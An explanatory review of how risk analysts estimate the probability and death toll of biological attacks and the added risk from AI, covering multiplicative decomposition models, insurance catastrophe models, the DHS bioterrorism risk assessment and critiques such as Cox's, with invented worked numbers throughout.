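# Models that multiply out the probability and consequences of AI-enabled biological attacks

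## How a biological attack is split into factors

A decomposition model estimates a risk by multiplying the factors that produce it. For a biological attack, the factors are roughly how many people could attempt one, what share of them do, how often an attempt succeeds, and how many people die when it does. Engineers and insurers have long estimated the risk of rare accidents this way, and terrorism analysts adopted the method in the 2000s. More recently, researchers have used it to estimate how much the risk changes when would-be attackers have capable AI systems, chiefly large language models (the programs behind chatbots) and software that helps design biological molecules.

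The chance of a mass-casualty biological attack can't be estimated by counting past cases, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. There have been few deliberate biological attacks. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, lists the usual examples: the contamination of salad bars in the United States in 1984, the attempts of the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in 1993, and the American letter attacks of 2001. These attacks have little in common, and none killed more than a handful of people. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the modern base rate of successful sophisticated attacks at "effectively zero".

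The record is even thinner for attacks that involve AI. A September 2026 New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, noted that past examples of biological misuse of AI had mostly come from research settings. The article was based on Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026), which includes biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is partial evidence about who seeks help, since it covers only the users whom one company caught on its own models, and a blocked user is still far from carrying out an attack.

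If attacks of a given kind occur at a constant rate, fifty years without one are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate up to about 6 percent a year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, without calculating one, that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound. But a rate below 6 percent could be anything from negligible to alarming, and the bound is based on years in which attackers had no AI.

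Some factors are easier to estimate than the overall risk. Statistical offices count people with science degrees, epidemiologists have studied the death tolls of natural pandemics, and experimenters can compare how novices perform a task with and without a chatbot. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, rates the evidence on the number of potential actors and on deaths as high, and the evidence on how many of those actors would want to cause an epidemic as low. Splitting the risk into factors still leaves plenty of guesswork, but it shows which factors rest on guesses, so a reader who rejects the final number can identify the factor they disagree with.

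How far to split an attack is a matter of judgment. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI point out that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, match the narrow tests that developers run on AI systems, and show which steps an attack depends on. But each further split requires the analyst to specify a mechanism, and real attackers may use a different one. Two experts may also have different attacks in mind when they answer neighbouring questions, so that the product of their answers doesn't correspond to any single attack. Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting once an expert can estimate each piece. They leave out steps that an attack doesn't need, and they don't split a step if data exist on its overall outcome.

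### The general formula

Most of these models start from the same three terms, which Anterola and colleagues write for each attack pathway:

expected harm per year = number of attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one success in the year. Multiplying it by deaths per success gives expected deaths per year, which is the probability of each outcome times its deaths, summed over all outcomes. An expectation of 100 deaths a year could mean that most years have no deaths and one attack per century kills 10,000 people.

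Insurers often use only two factors, event rate and loss size. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows their compound Poisson process, in which harmful events arrive at random at some average rate and each event's loss is drawn from a distribution of loss sizes. Expected annual loss is then the rate times the average loss. This model is compact, but its single rate combines everything about who the attackers are and what stops them, which are the things AI might change.

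So analysts of AI risk usually expand the formula:

expected deaths per year = actor pool × capable share × attempt rate × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × deaths per success

The actor pool is everyone who could in principle attempt an attack, whether or not they want to. Capable actors are those in the pool who could carry out the technical and practical steps if they tried. The attempt rate is the share of capable actors who try in a given year. Murray and colleagues add a separate factor for attempts per actor where one actor may try repeatedly. Each p is a stage probability, the chance of completing one step of the attack given that all earlier steps succeeded.

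An actor's competence can affect both the number of actors counted in this formula and their probability of success at each stage, but it should be counted only once. If the pool includes only capable actors, the stage probabilities should apply to those actors alone and cover mistakes, bad luck and detection by the police. If the pool includes everyone, the stage probabilities must also account for incompetence. Either approach works, but comparing factors with the same name from different models can be misleading.

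A single product of factors describes one kind of attack. Murray and colleagues sort possible attacks by actor, target and type, choose representative combinations and build a separate model for each. The sum of the results covers only the combinations that someone thought to include.

### Conditional stage probabilities

Multiplying stage probabilities is exact if each one is conditional on the stages before it. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Errors arise when an analyst instead multiplies unconditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each stage across everyone who might attempt it.

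In a hypothetical set of 100 groups, 20 complete the first of two stages and 10 of those complete the second, so the true success rate is 10 percent. Multiplying the first-stage rate by the second-stage rate among groups that completed the first gives the right answer, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But if two of the 80 groups that failed the first stage would have completed the second when given the finished work from the first, the second-stage rate across all 100 groups is 12 percent. Using that rate instead gives 0.2 × 0.12, or 2.4 percent, which is less than a quarter of the true rate.

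The error arises because the two stages draw on the same ability. Anterola and colleagues expect this in biology, where a team that clears one laboratory stage is likelier to clear the next through shared practical skill; they therefore set stage probabilities separately for each level of actor. Dependence can also run the other way. Long preparation may improve the technical work and give investigators more time to notice it, and in that case unconditional values overstate the risk. (Where an attacker can complete a stage by any of several routes, the stage probability has to combine them all.)

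The chain rule covers only the stages of an attack. Walsh warns that probability and consequence also depend on each other. A choice that makes an attack more harmful may make a step harder, and an unusual or severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response, which reduces the death toll. An analyst estimating deaths per successful attack should therefore consider only the attacks that would succeed.

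### Baseline, uplift and the contribution of AI

The baseline is the risk, or the value of a single factor, without the AI system in question. Uplift is how much access to AI changes a factor. Analysts state it as a ratio or in percentage points. The choice matters because rises from 10 to 50 percent and from 0.02 to 0.1 percent are both fivefold, but the first is 40 points and the second is 0.08 points.

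The contribution of AI to the risk is harm with AI minus baseline harm:

AI contribution = (attempts × success × harm, with AI) − (attempts × success × harm, baseline)

The estimate of AI's contribution depends on what "without AI" means. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A developer who instead compared a new model with last year's models would report a smaller contribution, because the baseline would already include the help those earlier models provide.

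AI can affect every factor in the product. It may enlarge the pool of capable actors by giving people knowledge they lacked. It may also lead more of them to try, because success looks likelier, or let each one try more often, because planning takes less time. It may raise the chance of completing particular stages and make a successful attack worse. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the three-term formula to catastrophic terrorism in general and judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the rate of attempts and the chance of success. They call greater severity only a realistic possibility, since physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. They don't estimate the size of any of these changes. They also count the larger pool of capable actors as part of the attempt rate, while other models treat it as a separate factor.

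Opinion on severity may be changing. In 2024, Walsh preferred to assume, until proven otherwise, that AI-assisted and traditional engineering lead to outcomes of similar consequence. In September 2026, Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* described scientists who had used AI to produce novel viruses. Walsh's assumption now needs a supporting argument, though it may still hold, since a new virus is not necessarily deadlier.

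Defining AI's contribution as a difference from the baseline creates two complications. The contribution can be negative, because defenders use AI too, and better detection or faster treatment would lower some of the same factors. Some attacks may also have no baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI's companion study of computer attacks, notes that for an entirely new AI-enabled attack the baseline numbers of actors and attempts would both be zero. The difference is still meaningful in that case, although a ratio to zero is not, and the analyst has no past attacks on which to base the estimate.

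### A worked example

Suppose there is one attempt a year, with three stages and 10,000 deaths per success. These are invented round numbers. An AI system raises the probability of passing the first stage from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The probability of passing the third stage is 0.2 in one version of the example and 0.0002 in the other.

| | Third stage open | Third stage nearly closed |
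|---|---|---|
| Stage probabilities, baseline | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0002 |
| Chance of success, baseline | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of success with AI | 5 in 100 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 100 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 500 | 0.5 |
| AI contribution, deaths per year | 400 | 0.4 |

The risk rises fivefold in both columns. A closed stage lowers the risk with AI and the baseline risk by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same while the difference between them shrinks, here by a factor of a thousand. Anterola and colleagues write that large uplift at the informational stages may not substantially raise the chance of success while physical stages stay very hard, but this holds only in absolute terms. Much argument over AI and biological weapons comes down to this distinction, since "AI multiplies the risk by five" and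 "AI adds almost nothing" can both be true of the same model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) accordingly urged analysts to study the whole chain, including access to materials, skills and facilities, instead of the biological capabilities of AI models alone.

A later change would also matter most at the nearly closed stage. If something raised it from 0.0002 to 0.2 with no help at the first stage, expected deaths would go from 0.1 to 100 a year. With both changes they would reach 500, even though the increases from each change alone add up to only about 100. Righetti notes in a footnote that removing more than one barrier can have a multiplicative effect. An AI system that looks harmless given today's barriers may therefore add substantial risk once another technology has weakened one of them.

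The fivefold result assumes that the probabilities of the later stages stay the same when the first one rises, which may not hold. Suppose AI gets all 100 groups through the first stage, instead of 20. If most of the additional groups cannot manage the second stage, perhaps 12 groups succeed where 10 did before. The conditional probability of the second stage has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, and the overall risk has risen by a fifth. An analyst who kept the old value would have predicted 50 successes. The same AI system might also help at the second stage, which would make the drop smaller.

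### Estimating uncertain factors

The factors in a real model have to be estimated. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list historical data, models and expert judgment as sources for estimating likelihood, and describe the AI risk estimates of the time as highly unreliable. Estimates for biological attacks rely heavily on expert judgment.

Elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgments from experts. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group, and revise them before the analysts combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. To check its baseline estimates for computer attacks, the team secretly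 falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with abundant incident data, and biologists have no comparable record to help them notice a false number.

If an expert gives a 90 percent credible interval of 1 to 20 percent for a stage, they think there is a 90 percent chance that the true value lies in that range. The width of the interval reflects the expert's uncertainty about that value, and more evidence could narrow it. It does not describe how much results would vary from one attack to the next.

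Monte Carlo simulation carries such ranges through the multiplication. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The products form a distribution of the result. Walsh gave an early demonstration using data from a 2024 OpenAI experiment, in which 50 participants with a chatbot and the internet, and 50 with only the internet, wrote answers to five tasks on planning a biological attack. Walsh used the experts' accuracy scores as stand-ins for five stage probabilities, ran 10,000 simulations and fixed the consequence at a notional 100,000 deaths. This gave 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, so 1,200 were attributed to the chatbot.

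Those figures do not include an attempt rate, so they are per attempt, not per year. They correspond to success chances of 0.5 and 1.7 percent, which five equally likely stages would produce if the chance of success at each rose from about 0.35 to 0.44. Modest gains at every stage compound into more than a threefold rise, even though, by Walsh's account, OpenAI had found no statistical difference between the two groups' ability to develop a plan. The main weakness of the calculation is that it uses scores for written answers as probabilities. These scores do not measure the chance of carrying out a step, or that chance given success at the previous step. Walsh offered the exercise as an illustration of the method.

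A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. A node for an attacker's skill might point to two stages, making success at both more likely when skill is high. The network then accounts for the dependence between stages seen in the 100 groups, and analysts can use new information about one quantity to update the others. However, they must elicit more numbers, because each table needs an entry for every combination of values of the quantities that feed into it.

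## Threat, vulnerability and consequence: the formula and the insurance models

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials had to divide security money among cities, and insurers had to work out what covering terrorism might cost them. Both used models much simpler than a Bayesian network, built on three factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. In a flood model, threat is the yearly chance that the river reaches a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails to hold it, and consequence is the damage that follows.

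### The three terms

Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined threat, vulnerability and consequence as they apply to terrorism in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). In the formula, a vertical bar means "given that".

- Threat = P(attack occurs), the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period.
- Vulnerability = P(damage | attack occurs).
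- Consequence = E(damage | attack occurs and causes damage), the average size of the damage when there is any.

The product of threat, vulnerability and consequence is the expected damage over the period, such as deaths per year. Deaths, injuries and property losses each need their own calculation. In one of RAND's examples, a hotel and a fortified military base are equally likely to face a car bomb, so the threat is the same. The hotel is more vulnerable because the bomb is more likely to do serious damage there.

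RAND's threat term combines in one number how many potential attackers there are, what share of them are capable, and how often they attempt an attack. Groups that give up or fail while preparing also lower this number, because their efforts do not count as attacks. Vulnerability applies only once an attack is under way. A chatbot might help a biological attacker with planning and technical work, which come before that point. AI would therefore mostly raise the threat in RAND's version of the formula and leave vulnerability almost unchanged.

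RAND defined threat by type of attack because a budget decision depends more on which targets are in danger than on who endangers them. This definition makes sense for allocating guards to stadiums, but it is less useful for judging whether AI has made more actors capable of an attack or made already capable actors more eager to attempt one.

### The formula at the Department of Homeland Security

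The Department of Homeland Security used threat, vulnerability and consequence to help distribute grants. In 2008 its emergency management agency, FEMA, awarded more than $7 billion, over half of it through programmes that included some form of risk analysis. Congress required FEMA to consider all three factors, but FEMA did not have the staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them.

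According to the National Research Council, FEMA then gave threat a weight of 20 percent in most programmes and consequence a weight of 80 percent. Such weights make sense only when the terms are added, because multiplying every city's threat by 0.2 in a product would leave each city's share of the risk unchanged. Population dominated the consequence term, so the council concluded that FEMA was, to a first approximation, using population as a substitute for risk.

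The council also objected to false precision. In an illustrative calculation for downtown Chicago, the department's security index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after hypothetical improvements, and officials described this as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The council pointed out that if each index could be off by 20 percent, the order of the two might be reversed.

The formula is still widely used. In *New risk assessment model*, Riedman (July 2026) called it standard across security and emergency management, though he was proposing a replacement.

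### How the insurance models work

Insurers already relied on catastrophe-modelling firms to simulate thousands of possible hurricanes or earthquakes and estimate the loss from each. Risk Management Solutions (RMS) released a terrorism model in September 2002, which drew on game theory and an elicitation with senior American officials, according to Insurance Journal (2002). RMS's *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* (2006) reports that the firm had well over 100 insurers, reinsurers and brokers among its users. AIR, a competitor now owned by Verisk, also built a terrorism model. Verisk's *Terrorism Models* offers attack scenarios, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones, in the United States and 27 other countries.

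RMS (2010) divided the probability side of its model into four steps. The first is to build a catalogue of possible attacks by pairing targets with the weapons someone might use against them. By about 2013, according to RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, the catalogue held more than 90,000 attacks on 9,800 targets, and 47,000 of those attacks were chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks on American targets.

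The model then estimates the relative likelihood of each attack. Experts rank cities and types of target, and judge the logistical burden of each weapon. RMS combines these judgments using a rule from game theory, the study of how opponents make choices in response to each other. RMS assumes that terrorists try to cause the greatest loss that security allows, which makes accessible weapons and famous targets in large cities more likely choices.

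In the third step, RMS estimates the number of attempted and successful attacks per year from plots that ended in American court convictions and the few that the police missed. The chance that the police stop a plot rises with the number of people in it, since each one may leak information. The last step allows for several attacks at once. RMS also lowers the chance of further attacks after a successful attack, because security services respond forcefully.

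The analysts then calculate a loss for every attack in the catalogue. For a biological release, they simulate indoor and outdoor locations and different winds, and compare the affected area with a database of buildings and people.

RMS reported that its modelled frequency closely matched the record of American plots, including near misses, in the decade after 2001. This is decent evidence for the model's total number of attacks, but it doesn't test the share that are biological, because the US plots that RMS listed as having escaped the police all involved explosives. That share depends on expert judgment, and RMS let its clients switch between alternative "risk outlooks" to see how much such judgments affected their results.

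### A loss-exceedance curve by hand

The main output of these models is a loss-exceedance curve, which gives, for each amount, the chance of losing at least that much in a year. Insurers often express that chance as a return period. A 100-year loss has a 1 percent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year.

A catalogue of four invented attacks is enough to build an insurance model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a successful attack each year, and never more than one attack in a year. Experts divide the 10 percent among the four attacks.

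| Scenario | Share of attacks | Annual chance | Loss | Annual chance of at least this loss | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological release | 1% | 0.1% | $200 billion | 0.1% | $200 million |
| Chemical release | 4% | 0.4% | $20 billion | 0.5% | $80 million |
| Truck bomb | 15% | 1.5% | $5 billion | 2% | $75 million |
| Car bomb | 80% | 8% | $1 billion | 10% | $80 million |

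The fifth column is the exceedance curve, a running total of the attacks' annual chances, added in order from the largest loss to the smallest. A loss of at least $20 billion can come from the chemical or the biological release, so its annual chance is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 percent. The last column is each attack's annual chance multiplied by its loss, and its entries add up to an average annual loss of $435 million.

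The biological release makes up 1 percent of the attacks and 46 percent of the average loss. Yet an insurer could easily overlook it. RMS describes 100, 250 and 500 years as the return periods that reinsurers commonly use. Here those losses are $5 billion, $20 billion and $20 billion, and the biological release appears only at 1,000 years. (A real model allows for more than one attack a year, and RMS's published curves add up all the losses in each year.)

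### Published biological losses and who would pay

RMS published figures for two simulated biological attacks on Philadelphia. The larger causes $216 billion in losses and 60,000 deaths, and the smaller causes $44 billion and 10,000 deaths. Property accounts for nearly three-fifths of the loss in each case, even though biological agents don't destroy buildings. RMS explains that decontamination is slow and expensive, and that fear keeps businesses closed for longer.

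RMS estimated only the consequences of these attacks and gave no annual probability for either. Actual attacks have killed far fewer people. *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), published by the Geneva Association, an international body of insurance companies, cites a database that attributes 15 deaths worldwide to biological attacks by non-state groups between 1990 and 2023. The association warns that analysts can always design a scenario with extreme losses, and that nobody knows how much weight to give a very unlikely one. Neither Philadelphia scenario involves a contagious disease, so the figures are a poor guide to the pandemics that worry many analysts of AI.

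Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, American insurers must offer terrorism cover with commercial property policies, and the federal government pays up to 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible. But most property policies exclude CBRN attacks, and the federal programme covers them only where the underlying policy does. Workers' compensation, which pays for injuries and deaths on the job, is the main exception, because state laws prevent insurers from excluding these attacks. Some states also require fire policies to cover fires that follow an attack.

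The programme limits combined payments by government and insurers to $100 billion a year. In the larger Philadelphia scenario, workers' compensation comes to $91 billion, which would use up most of that limit. Owners would bear most of the $125 billion in property losses unless Congress decided to help them afterwards.

### AI in the insurance models

No insurer or modelling firm is publicly known to have added AI to such a model by 2026. In 2025, the Geneva Association and its partner, a forum of national terrorism insurance pools, listed AI among the technologies that could help attackers. They still described quantifying the risk with the probability of an attack, the probability of success and the loss, with no term for AI. Moody's, which now owns RMS, has introduced a terrorism model with an updated simulation method. Commercial models are largely confidential, so a firm may have adjusted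 its model for AI without announcing it.

In a model like RMS's, AI would most obviously affect the logistical burden of each weapon. If experts decided that AI had made biological attacks easier to prepare, those attacks would receive a larger share of the total likelihood. The analysts would then have to decide whether the total also rises or whether the same terrorists switch from bombs to biological weapons.

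Suppose that in the four-attack example AI doubles the annual chance of the biological release to 0.2 percent and changes nothing else. The average annual loss rises from $435 million to $635 million, and the 500-year loss rises from $20 billion to $200 billion. The 100-year and 250-year losses don't change, so an insurer that managed its business by those two figures would have no reason to react.

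### Cox's critique

The best-known criticism of the formula is Louis Anthony Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). Cox, a risk analyst, argued that the formula ignores correlations among its three terms. When vulnerability and consequence are high at the same times or places, multiplying their averages understates the risk, possibly by enough to rank two targets in the wrong order.

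Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stadium and a railway station each have a 1 percent chance of being attacked in a year, on a random day. The stadium is busy on half of all days. On busy days, an attack there has a 0.9 chance of causing deaths, and kills 900 people if it does. On quiet days, the chance is 0.1 and the toll is 100. At the station, an attack on any day has a 0.6 chance of causing deaths, and kills 500 people if it does.

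| | Stadium | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Threat per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average vulnerability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average deaths per damaging attack, by day | 500 | 500 |
| Product of the averages, deaths per year | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| True expected deaths per year | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Multiplying the averages ranks the station first. The stadium's true figure requires multiplying within each kind of day before averaging: 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.9 × 900 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100) = 4.1, so an official who protected the station first would have chosen the wrong site. If the attacker deliberately picked a busy day, threat would also be correlated with vulnerability and consequence, and the stadium's figure would rise to 8.1.

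RAND's definitions avoid the error on random days. RAND defined consequence as the average damage in attacks that succeed. Nine out of ten successful attacks on the stadium happen on busy days, so the average toll in those attacks is 820, not 500. Multiplying 0.01 × 0.5 × 820 gives 4.1. Cox's objection applies to analysts who estimate the three terms separately and then multiply them. That is an easy mistake when separate teams assess threats, assess buildings and model casualties.

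Cox also objected that risks calculated with the formula do not simply add up. RAND had partly acknowledged this, noting that a nuclear attack on one target would change the risk to everything around it. Cox further argued that a ranking by risk does not show where money would do the most good. RAND conceded that New York may face more risk than Des Moines, but that protection may be more cost-effective in Des Moines. Cox also found the numbers subjective and ambiguous, and preferred models in which the defender works out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence.

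In 2010 the National Research Council endorsed threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organise an analysis, but judged that simply multiplying them was inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. Analysts could in principle account for correlations between the factors by estimating conditional distributions and multiplying those. Feedbacks are harder to account for, such as when guards at a stadium lead an attacker to choose a station instead.

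Some risk analysts defended the formula. Barry Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted in Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). Ezell later replied that he and his colleagues had already identified the limitations, that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that nobody had shown the framework to do better than chance.

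Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but a counterexample can't show how often the formula misranks real targets. Ezell's point about scale is also fair. There have been so few attacks that any ranking is hard to test.

In biological attacks, the chance of success and the likely death toll are probably strongly correlated, because skill raises both. Suppose one group in ten has a 10 percent chance of success and would kill 10,000 people if it succeeded, while the other nine each have a 1 percent chance and would kill 100. Multiplying the average chance by the average toll gives about 21 expected deaths per attempt. Multiplying chance by toll for each group first, then averaging the results, gives about 101.

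## The US government's bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

In 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could decide which defences to fund. DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, built a far more detailed model than the three-factor formula DHS used for grants. The results are classified, and much of what the public knows about the method comes from *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a review that DHS commissioned from the National Research Council.

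### How the assessment worked

The model was an event tree, a branching diagram of the ways a sequence of steps might turn out. Each path from start to end is one scenario, and its probability is the product of the conditional probabilities along that path, as with the stages of a decomposition model. DHS took the method from studies of nuclear reactor safety.

The tree had 17 stages, starting with how often a group attempts attacks and ending with whether the authorities detect one. Twelve stages represented the attacker's decisions, such as the choice of target, and five represented chances to stop or detect the attack. Separate models estimated the deaths at the end of each path. In principle the tree allowed about a billion paths, but many ended early because the plot failed. The largest tree for a single biological agent had 192,928 scenarios.

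For each branch, a group of experts agreed on an average probability and gave some indication of the range, and analysts turned these estimates into a distribution. Most of these experts worked at Battelle, according to the National Research Council, though DHS has said that intelligence analysts judged what terrorists would choose.

For each of the 28 agents, the analysts assumed that an attacker had already chosen it and ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 500 draws to estimate the average, 5th percentile and 95th percentile of expected deaths. They then weighted each agent's results by the chance that an attacker would choose that agent, and scaled the results so that the average risks summed to 1.

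A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. At 50,000 deaths, such a scenario would add 0.000005 to the expected death toll, so an agent's rank depended on the sum of a great many of these contributions.

DHS meant the rankings to guide spending on research and on medical countermeasures such as vaccines. Its analysts also reran the model with altered inputs to find out which unknowns mattered most and which defences would lower the risk. They produced a separate ranking for attacks that killed more than a certain number of people.

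### The 2008 review

The National Research Council first issued an interim report based only on briefings. DHS later quoted that report as calling the method "adequate but incomplete". After studying the full assessment, the council made 13 recommendations, the last of which was that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

One objection was that the final step, which divided each agent's risk by the total, hid the size of the risk. In the committee's example, cheap detectors and a faster response cut the expected harm from every agent to a third of its previous level, yet no number in the published ranking changes. DHS (2008) replied, in a rebuttal of the draft review, that its White House customers wanted relative risks and that the division could be removed at the push of a button. That answers the technical complaint, but a ranking of agents can't show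 whether biodefence deserves more money than some other programme.

The committee also found errors in how the assessment treated repeat attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once, and each further attack succeeds with probability λ until the authorities stop the group. The expected number of successful attacks, including the first, is 1 / (1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The 2006 assessment used 1 + λ / (1 + λ)², which gives 1.25. A later briefing replaced this with 1 + λ / (1 − λ)², which gives 91. The analysts multiplied deaths by the expected number of successful attacks, so the error mattered wherever repeat attacks were likely. The committee wanted to drop the repeat-attack stage altogether, because a first attack would change defences so much that the old probabilities would no longer apply. DHS conceded only one mathematical mistake in the whole assessment, which it had corrected for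 the 2008 edition and said had not affected the results.

The committee also advised DHS to remove needless complexity, including by eliciting a single probability for each branch instead of a distribution. If an expert thinks a branch's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the analyst can use the average, 0.2, to calculate expected deaths. This simplification loses the spread of possible results, and it can bias the estimate of expected deaths if the errors at different stages are correlated.

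The committee thought the disease-spread models required data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list, which made the results look more precise than they were. It also found the software slow and dependent on its creators. The 2006 report lacked a complete mathematical description of the model. DHS answered that the committee had examined a disease model proposed for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used models of that type for only six contagious agents.

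### An attacker who can see the defence

The committee's most serious objection was to the twelve stages that represent the attacker's decisions. It wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". An event tree works for storms because raising one levee doesn't change the chance of a storm elsewhere. But a terrorist group may look at the defences before choosing, so strengthening one defence may change the probability of an attack elsewhere.

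Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group is choosing between attack X, which would kill 1,000 people on average, and attack Y, which would kill 800. Experts put the chance that it will choose X at 70 percent. The defender can afford either to cut deaths from X by 90 percent, to cut deaths from Y by 90 percent, or to halve deaths from both.

| Defence | Deaths if X | Deaths if Y | Expected deaths, attacker's choice fixed at 70–30 | Expected deaths, attacker chooses after seeing the defence |
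|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 800 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Protect against X | 100 | 800 | 310 | 800 |
| Protect against Y | 1,000 | 80 | 724 | 1,000 |
| Halve both | 500 | 400 | 470 | 500 |

With fixed probabilities, protecting against X looks best, at 310 expected deaths. A decision tree replaces the 70–30 split with the assumption that the group picks whichever attack is deadlier under each defence. If the defender protects against X, the group switches to Y and 800 people die. Halving both is then the best option, at 500 deaths.

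The same assumption affects estimates of what AI adds. Suppose AI doubles the deaths attack Y would cause, from 800 to 1,600, and there is no defence. With the split fixed at 70–30, expected deaths rise by 240, from 940 to 1,180. If the group always picks the deadlier attack, expected deaths rise by 600, from 1,000 to 1,600.

DHS objected that such a decision tree assumes an implausibly well-informed attacker. The government could not always predict how many people a biological attack would kill, so a terrorist group would be unlikely to know which option would kill the most. A realistic tree would need to use the number of deaths the attackers expect, and there is even less evidence on that.

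This is a good objection to the last column of the table, but it doesn't justify a fixed split. If the defender protects against X, expected deaths are 100 plus 700 times the chance that the group chooses Y. Halving expected deaths from both X and Y gives 470 if the split stays at 70–30. Protecting against X is therefore better until the chance of Y rises from 30 percent to about 53 percent. The choice of defence depends on how strongly the group reacts, which a fixed split ignores.

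DHS also argued that the intelligence analysts had taken terrorists' goals into account when they gave their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that this was possible. Such judgments may give a reasonable estimate of the risk under existing defences. But DHS had wanted the assessment to guide investment in new defences, and to compare those, the analysts would need to give a new set of probabilities for each one.

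Some of the committee's members went further in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio et al., 2008). They argued that the method would have made the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon. This argument is weaker, because any exact scenario is improbable and an event tree adds up all the scenarios before anyone judges the total. The total is too low only if the experts underestimate the probability of the scenarios that attackers would seek out.

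The National Research Council recommended supplementing event trees with models such as decision trees, a game theory model, and a three-step optimisation, and warned that perhaps none of them would be adequate alone. In the optimisation, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with what it has bought. The analyst searches for the investments that leave the smallest loss after all three steps.

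### What attackers know and defenders don't

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed the objection further with Cox. Their 2011 paper includes a case in which keeping the risk assessment secret does not help. An attacker can choose attack A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack and cut its death toll to 100,000, or spread the budget across both and cut each death toll to 200,000.

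On these figures the attacker should choose B, so a conventional analysis recommends concentrating on B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40 percent chance that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker turns to A. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- Concentrating on B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Spreading the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

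Spreading the budget saves 36,000 more lives than concentrating it on B, even though the defender's original probabilities were correct. Brown and Cox add that concentrating on B would still be right if the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker could learn.

Past data can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, both elite and ordinary attackers succeed more often with method B than with method A. Elite attackers succeed 91 percent of the time with B and 50 percent with A, and ordinary attackers 10 percent with B and 5 percent with A. But A looks more dangerous in the overall record, where 46 percent of A attacks and 11 percent of B attacks have succeeded, because ordinary attackers made nearly all the B attempts. Better protection against A would therefore push attackers towards the method that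 works better for them. Anterola and colleagues use separate probabilities for each level of actor, which would avoid this error if there were enough information to set them.

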